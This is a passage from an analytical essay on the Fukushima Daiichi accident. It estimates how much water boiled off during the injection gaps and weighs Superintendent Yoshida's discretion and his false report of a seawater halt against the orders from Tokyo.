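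The decay heat can be used to estimate roughly how much water might have boiled away during each gap. A standard formula that allows for how long the reactor had been running gives about 6 megawatts 28 hours after shutdown, slightly less than the 7 megawatts obtained by assuming half of one per cent of full power. Six megawatts is enough to boil away about 8 tonnes of water an hour, or 7 to 8 tonnes in 55 minutes. TEPCO's design figures, which match 1.9 megawatts to 2.6 cubic metres of water an hour (about 2.6 tonnes), give almost the same answer. By 14 March the decay heat had fallen to somewhat under 5 megawatts.

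| Period | Length | Reason for the gap | Water the decay heat could boil off (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March, 14:53 to 19:04 | 4 h 11 min | Fresh water ran out, then the explosion tore the seawater hoses | 35 tonnes |
| 12 March, 19:25 to 20:20 | 55 min | None: the false chronology's halt | 7 or 8 tonnes |
| 12 March, 21:45 to 23:50 | 2 h 5 min | TEPCO's table gives no reason | 17 tonnes |
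| 14 March, 01:10 to 20:00 | 18 h 50 min | The seawater pit ran low | 120 tonnes |

The estimate leaves out the heat already stored in the molten fuel and any heat from further reactions with zirconium, both of which would raise the figures. It also assumes that all the water touches the fuel. At TEPCO's calculated flow of 10.8 cubic metres an hour, the pumping that Yoshida refused to stop would have delivered about 10 tonnes to the reactor, enough to keep pace with the decay heat. At 2 cubic metres an hour, it would have delivered less than 2 tonnes.

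Even on the generous figure, the disputed 55 minutes was a small part of the time Unit 1 spent without water. The pause on 14 March was about 20 times as long, and TEPCO could not find a clear effect of it in the readings. That could be because no water had been reaching the reactor before the pause, so it does not prove that water was useless. Either way, stopping for 55 minutes probably would not have changed the fate of the reactor. But a real stop could have lasted longer if Kan had taken longer to agree or the crews had struggled to restart the pumps.

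More simulation will not easily produce an exact answer. TEPCO has to enter the flow of water into MAAP, so it cannot use the program to find out how much arrived. *Water Injection Influence for Accident Progression in Fukushima Dai-ichi Unit 1*, by Sakai, Fujii and Nishida, also describes the effective flow into the reactor vessel as still unknown and very important to the analysis. Other programs have given different results for the same accident, partly because their users started from different assumptions. In *東京電力福島第一原子力発電所炉内状況把握の解析・評価*, Ito, Pellegrini and colleagues (2016) ran two of them on Unit 1 under identical conditions to investigate whether the remaining differences came from the numerical methods or from the physics in the models.

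According to Mizokami, specialists around the world now agree on the basic course of the accident. They do not yet understand how the bottom of the vessel failed, or how far the molten fuel ate into the concrete at Units 1 and 3. Robots inside Unit 1 found damage to the concrete support under the reactor that specialists had not predicted. A little extra water on 12 March might have made some difference to these parts of the accident, which are also the parts the models simulate least reliably. Mizokami expects to learn more when TEPCO can analyse fuel removed from the reactors.

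### The water that came too late

Cooling could have made a much larger difference on the afternoon of 11 March. Unit 1's isolation condenser stopped when the tsunami cut the power at about 15:37, but for hours the plant's leaders thought it was still running. In *TEPCO and its governance*, Toshihiro Okuyama, who investigated the accident for the private Independent Investigation Commission, writes that the condenser's operator and his immediate superior knew it had stopped. They did not tell the shift supervisor, who was in the same control room. He strongly suspected it, but his suspicion never reached the emergency room, and Yoshida, TEPCO headquarters and the government continued to believe that the condenser was cooling the reactor.

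At about 17:15 the plant's engineering team estimated from the falling water level that the top of the fuel would be exposed in about an hour, close to the time of 18:10 that TEPCO's simulation later produced. The estimate should have raised doubts about the condenser, because the water would not have been falling so fast if the condenser had been working properly. Yoshida admitted missing this warning, even though the head of the engineering team sat at the main table.

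Hearing it would not by itself have put water in the reactor. Yoshida had already asked for ways to use the fire-fighting pipes, and according to TEPCO's interim report of December 2011, operators had the diesel fire pump on standby from about 17:30 while they set up a route into the reactor. By the time they had the pump running, the simulated water level had been below the bottom of the fuel for more than an hour, and the pump was too weak for the pressure in the reactor. A reactor of this type normally runs at about 7 megapascals, and the fire engines could pump at about 1.

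The operators needed batteries to open the relief valves and bring the pressure down, but the plant had no spares. Staff took batteries out of their own cars and drove to hardware shops in Iwaki, 30 to 70 kilometres away. According to Okuyama, this delayed the work until the morning of 13 March. At Unit 1 the pressure fell in the early hours of 12 March without anyone lowering it, probably because the vessel or a pipe connected to it had failed. But the diesel pump also broke down that night, and staff could not restart it with fresh fuel or new batteries.

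A fire engine injected the first 1,300 litres of fresh water at about 04:00. Regular injection began at 05:46, more than 14 hours after the power failed. The engine drove back and forth between a fire tank and the inlet, carrying about 1,000 litres each time. In the three and a half hours to 09:15 it delivered 6,000 litres, less than the decay heat could boil off in one hour. Crews later ran a hose from the tank to the inlet so that the water could flow continuously. The plant had only three fire engines, and nearly everybody was busy with the venting at that stage.

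If Yoshida had known at 17:00 that the condenser was not working, he could have sent people to its valves or started the search for batteries sooner. It is much less certain that either step would have saved the core. In an earlier simulation, TEPCO assumed that the condenser worked when operators opened one of its valves, for seven minutes from 18:18 and again from 21:30. The water level still fell to the bottom of the fuel, only slightly later. Yoshioka thinks it was too late to save the core before anybody in the emergency room could have acted. By his estimate, it would have survived only if operators had last started the condenser ten seconds earlier, before the tsunami hit. Whether the core could have been saved depends largely on how far two valves inside the containment stayed open, which TEPCO does not know.

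Okuyama blames the misunderstanding about the condenser for a "series of delays" in dealing with the accident. A TEPCO executive told him it was a failure of technique, because nobody had trained staff to repeat important messages back to each other in an emergency. Okuyama finds this explanation insufficient. Several employees knew, and he thinks at least one of them should have made the managers listen, by shouting if necessary. Hajimu Yamana, chairman of the public body that supports the plant's decommissioning, told him that investigators would probably have to interview people again once they had evidence from the equipment.

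## What the case shows about discretion on site

At Unit 1, Yoshida kept the pumps running against his headquarters' wishes. Over the next two days, advice from the Prime Minister's Office conflicted with his plans twice more, at Unit 3 and then at Unit 2, and both times he changed his plans. The Government Investigation Committee listed these three cases as exceptions to its finding that the Office's advice usually changed little. Together, the three cases are a fairer test of how much freedom a site superintendent should have than the refusal alone, which probably did little for the reactor.

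### Fresh water at Unit 3

In the early hours of 13 March, Unit 3 lost its last working high-pressure pump. Yoshida learned of this at 03:55 and decided to inject seawater with fire engines, and neither headquarters nor Muto objected. Crews had a hose line ready from the seawater pit by about 07:00, but they could not use it yet because the reactor's pressure was above 7 megapascals, far more than a fire engine could overcome. Staff were still taking batteries out of their cars to open the relief valves.

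Meanwhile, Kaieda, Madarame, a senior NISA official and a TEPCO department head were discussing Unit 3 on the fifth floor of the Prime Minister's Office. According to the Government Investigation Committee, someone remarked that seawater would mean scrapping the reactor, and others suggested using any fresh water left in the plant's tanks. They did not know whether Yoshida had checked the tanks, so the department head telephoned him and said that people at the Office thought the plant should use fresh water as far as possible.

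The department head was only passing on opinions, but Yoshida understood them as the wish of the whole Office, including Kan. He also had some reason to think fresh water might work. A fire engine had just arrived from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and could fetch water from more distant tanks, and he had asked for water trucks. After headquarters and Muto again raised no objection, he told the crews to stop preparing for seawater. They searched through radioactive rubble for the buried openings of the fire tanks, then laid new hoses.

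Fresh water began flowing at 09:25, soon after the batteries had opened a relief valve. It ran out at 12:20, and seawater injection did not start until 13:12. The committee accepted that the change of plan had not delayed the first injection, since the crews had to wait for the batteries anyway. But the change left the reactor without enough water for about 52 minutes and sent workers back into high radiation to rebuild a line they had already finished. A weak diesel pump was running during the gap, so a little water may have gone in. The plant's accident procedures called for 25 cubic metres an hour, or nearly 22 over those 52 minutes. A water truck that arrived at about 15:00 carried only 1.9 tonnes.

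Following the advice therefore caused an interruption at Unit 3 almost as long as the one at Unit 1 that the opposition attacked Kan for, which never happened. The conversation in Tokyo also shows that at least one person there, whom the committee does not identify, was worried about losing a reactor to seawater, the motive that critics attributed to TEPCO.

### Venting and depressurising at Unit 2

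A steam-driven pump kept water flowing into Unit 2 for almost three days. At 13:25 on 14 March, Yoshida concluded that it had stopped. Fire engines had to take over, but the reactor pressure was once again too high for them to inject water. Opening the relief valves would send steam into the suppression chamber, a ring-shaped tank of water that normally condenses it. The water was already almost 150°C, and Yoshida feared that it could not condense much more steam and that the rising pressure might break the tank. He wanted to open a vent from the containment first, then depressurise the reactor and inject seawater.

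The group on the fifth floor now included Takekuro, Kan's adviser Goshi Hosono and engineers from the manufacturer Toshiba. They agreed that plant staff should depressurise the reactor and inject water immediately to protect the fuel, without waiting for the vent. Madarame telephoned Yoshida with this advice. Yoshida took it seriously and raised it with headquarters over the video link, but staff at both the plant and headquarters still preferred to open the vent first.

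Between 16:00 and 16:30, the repair team reported that it could not open the vent valve and needed more time. TEPCO's president, Shimizu, decided that they could not wait and told Yoshida to follow Madarame's advice. Yoshida did so, while the repair team kept working on the vent.

Staff began trying to open the relief valves at 16:34, but the pressure did not fall far enough for the fire engines to inject water until 19:03. By then, staff at the plant and headquarters believed that the reactor fuel was completely uncovered. At 19:20 workers found that the fire engines had run out of fuel, and continuous injection started only at 19:57.

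The advice from Tokyo looks better here than it did at Unit 3. Shimizu would not leave the reactor without water for however long it took to open a vent. Yoshida had reasoned in much the same way at Unit 1, when he refused to stop the pumps without knowing when they would restart. Yoshida's fear for the suppression chamber was also reasonable. At about 06:00 the next morning, staff heard an explosion and the chamber's pressure reading dropped to zero, although this does not show that depressurising first caused the damage.

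The committee criticised plant staff for not monitoring the suppression chamber earlier. Staff could have connected batteries and a small generator to the chamber's gauges, but they took no readings until 04:30 on 14 March. If they had seen the chamber heating up, they would have had good reason to depressurise the reactor while the chamber's water could still condense the steam.

Yoshida refused at Unit 1, where obeying meant pumping no water at all. He gave way at Unit 3, where the choice was between two kinds of water, and at Unit 2, where everyone wanted water in the reactor but disagreed about the steps. Rank may also have mattered, since the company's president instructed him directly at Unit 2.

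### How much the site knew

The usual case for letting people on site decide is that they have the best information and the least time. Events at Fukushima Daiichi largely support this. On the evening of 12 March, NISA officials in Tokyo had only fragments of second-hand information and did not understand how difficult the hose work was. Their inspectors had already left the plant. The next morning Kaieda had inspectors posted there again to check the water injection, but they spent most of their time in a separate room, waiting for plant staff to bring them information. Early on 14 March, NISA still believed that the fire engines were drawing water straight from the sea. When it learned that they depended on a pit that was running low, it complained to TEPCO headquarters.

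Calls from Tokyo also took up Yoshida's time. Takekuro, the TEPCO department head, Hosono, Madarame, Edano and Kan all telephoned him. Several of them wanted information that headquarters could have given them if it had been better informed. A superintendent who had to get their agreement before every urgent step would have had little time to run the plant.

But being close to the reactors did not guarantee good decisions. At 02:42 on 13 March, the operators of Unit 3 shut down its high-pressure pump. They had been running it below its permitted speed for hours and their water-level gauge had failed, so they feared that the pump would break or was no longer delivering enough water. They planned to open the relief valves and switch to the diesel fire pump, but could not open the valves, probably because the batteries were too weak. They could not restart the high-pressure pump either.

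The operators had discussed the plan with a few colleagues in the emergency room, who thought it acceptable. None of those colleagues told the head of the operations team until 03:55, so Yoshida did not know that anyone had intended to stop the pump. The team head then misheard "manual stop" as "automatic stop" and announced that to the room. No effective injection reached Unit 3 until 09:25, almost seven hours after the operators had stopped the pump.

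The committee thought that wanting to switch pumps was not necessarily unreasonable. But the operators should have foreseen the weak batteries, and they could have tried the valves before giving up the only pump that worked. TEPCO's emergency plan gave the shift supervisor authority to make most operating decisions, but it required him to seek advice or instructions when a step could seriously affect the plant. The committee considered stopping this pump such a step.

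Like Yoshida at Unit 1, the operators acted on their own judgement while the people above them believed something else. They were closer to the controls than he was, and their decision turned out far worse. A rule that lets whoever is closest act without telling anyone would have permitted both decisions, so Yoshida's good judgement on 12 March is not enough to justify such a rule.

Yoshida also achieved less with his own authority than he expected. By the evening of 12 March he thought Unit 3 would eventually need the fire engines, and two were available. But the repair and operations teams regarded injecting water with them as somebody else's job, and the plant's fire brigade had not started preparing for it. When the operators stopped the pump, the reactor pressure was only 0.58 megapascals, and a typical TEPCO fire engine could deliver water at 0.85. The committee concluded that a fire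 engine standing ready could have injected water at once, without anyone opening a relief valve.

On 14 March Yoshida feared a hydrogen explosion at Unit 3 and withdrew the workers at about 06:30. An hour later, when the pressure had steadied, he consulted headquarters and sent them back because the reactors needed water. The building exploded at 11:01, injuring 11 people. Nobody could measure the hydrogen inside it, so Yoshida could not have known when it was safe, even with his knowledge of the site and advice from Tokyo.

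### The cost of the false report

Yoshida could have kept pumping without telling headquarters that he had stopped. The argument for discretion on site supports his decision to keep pumping but not the false report, because if people on site have the best information, others depend on them to report it accurately.

On 13 March, headquarters, the Prime Minister's Office and NISA used pressure readings from Unit 3 to forecast when the plant would vent it. Headquarters then told the plant to stop spraying water inside the containment, because the spraying affected the pressure the forecast relied on. This shows how directly people off site acted on what the plant reported.

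Most people in Yoshida's emergency room also believed that the seawater had stopped. During those 55 minutes, an engineer trying to explain a change in reactor pressure or work out how much seawater was left in the pit would have started from a false assumption. At the flow TEPCO later calculated, the fire engine would have used about 30 tonnes in that time. None of the inquiry's findings suggests that anyone made such a mistake, but Yoshida could not have known in advance that no one would.

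A site superintendent also cannot see everything that matters outside the plant. On the morning of 12 March, TEPCO and Fukushima Prefecture agreed to delay venting Unit 1 until residents of the nearby town of Okuma had left. At 09:02 plant staff believed, wrongly, that they had all gone. That evening Kan widened the evacuation zone from 10 to 20 kilometres, partly because he feared recriticality. The false report of a halt reached the government's crisis team in the basement soon afterwards. It did not reach Kan, which limited the harm it could do, because he never had to decide what to do about people living near a reactor he believed was getting no water.

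Yoshida's defenders can reply that an open refusal might have provoked a binding order to stop, forcing him to obey or break the law, whereas his deception kept the water flowing. This is a serious argument, but the government was unlikely to issue such an order. It would have had to reverse Kaieda's order to use seawater, against the advice of both Madarame and Takekuro. Kan approved the seawater as soon as the meeting resumed.

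Yoshida did not know how that meeting would end, and he had more reason to fear an order from his own company, because headquarters had already told him that a halt was unavoidable. Two days later at Unit 2, he openly preferred a different plan from Madarame's, and the president eventually overruled him. If Yoshida had openly refused to stop the injection at Unit 1, the president could have overruled him there too.

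But he could have told Takekuro and headquarters that the minister had ordered seawater, that stopping would endanger the reactor, and that he would keep pumping until someone with the authority to stop him gave a recorded order. This would have made the risk clear to the people who wanted the delay. He would have needed to hold out for less than an hour, although he could not have known that. If headquarters had insisted, he could still have given the secret instruction. It is therefore hard to defend the deception as the only way to keep the water flowing, but easier to excuse it as a decision made in minutes under extreme pressure.

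The argument also fails after about 20:20. Kan had approved the seawater and nobody was trying to halt it, so Yoshida no longer needed to protect the pumping. He nevertheless announced a "restart", and headquarters did not learn until late May that the pumping had never stopped. He could have corrected the record that night without putting the injection at risk, and spared NISA, parliament and the public a false chronology. An employer could reasonably thank him for continuing to pump and still object to the weeks of silence.

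### Settling authority beforehand

Yoshida would not have needed to choose between obedience and deceit if everyone had known who could order the seawater injection stopped. By the time Takekuro called, Shimizu had approved the injection and Kaieda had ordered it, so no further permission was needed to start. But there was no clear rule about who could halt it, so a request from Takekuro, who had no formal place in the chain of command, was enough to persuade headquarters.

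A better rule would let the site superintendent start and continue emergency cooling, and require a named person to record any order to stop it. It would protect the superintendent from vague pressure and give others an honest account of what the plant was doing. This would have helped at Unit 1, and perhaps at Unit 3, where Yoshida took a suggestion for an instruction, but it would not have settled the argument at Unit 2, where both sides wanted to cool the reactor and disagreed about how.

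In 2012 Japan limited the Prime Minister's formal powers in a nuclear emergency. The Prime Minister can still direct the response, but can no longer override technical safety judgements that belong to the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. This limit applies to formal orders. Takekuro made his request by telephone in March 2011, so the limit alone would not have prevented it.

In the United States, 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows a plant to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency when it must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted step would obviously protect them equally well. Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. The rules therefore assign the decision in advance to a qualified person on site. However, they deal with conflicts between an operator and a licence, and Yoshida's conflict was with his own company.

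Okuyama describes a Japanese rule that could create the kind of conflict the American rule addresses. An executive at one power company told Okuyama that the company must keep the legally required number of pump and generator vehicles at each plant, so it could not lend them to another plant, even one of its own. In 2011, Fukushima Daiichi relied on fire engines from other TEPCO sites. Kansai Electric, which runs plants in western Japan, said it could truck equipment to another plant if necessary, though the regulations do not clearly provide for this.

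TEPCO has also changed how its plants manage emergencies. According to Kobayashi, in *The Logistics of Responding to a Nuclear Emergency*, 27 people sat around Yoshida's main table in 2011, and the team heads competed for the microphone. Routine announcements, such as those about buses, drowned out the warning that Unit 1's water level was falling. TEPCO replaced this with a structure based on the US Incident Command System, in which each commander deals directly with only three to seven people. The plant head remains in charge and gives orders to the reactor supervisors and a few others responsible for areas such as information and supplies. TEPCO has also defined the skills and training each post requires.

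This should make it easier for a superintendent to hear an important warning, but the new structure will not help much if people are afraid to disagree. Okuyama reports that many close observers of TEPCO's management describe a culture in which staff obey their superiors without question, yet resist passively. He is writing about the company in general, but Yoshida's loud order and quiet instruction fit the description well. In its 2013 reform plan, TEPCO told middle managers to speak up when leaders neglected safety or put off decisions for too long. By that standard, Yoshida was right to resist on 12 March but should have done so openly.

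Practice may matter more than the wording of the plan. Two former leaders of the plant's repair team told Kobayashi that in drills before the accident, staff had behaved like actors following a script. The head of the plant would sometimes invent an extra problem, perhaps because he found the exercises too artificial. One of the former team leaders now wants repeated drills with no scenario given in advance. Such a drill could include a telephone call from someone important who asks the plant to stop cooling a reactor, so that the superintendent and headquarters can practise handling an open refusal.

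The government's part in crisis command is harder to reform. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022), which revisited the disaster ten years on, saw the same weakness in Japan's response to COVID-19, when the Prime Minister's Office still lacked an effective command structure.
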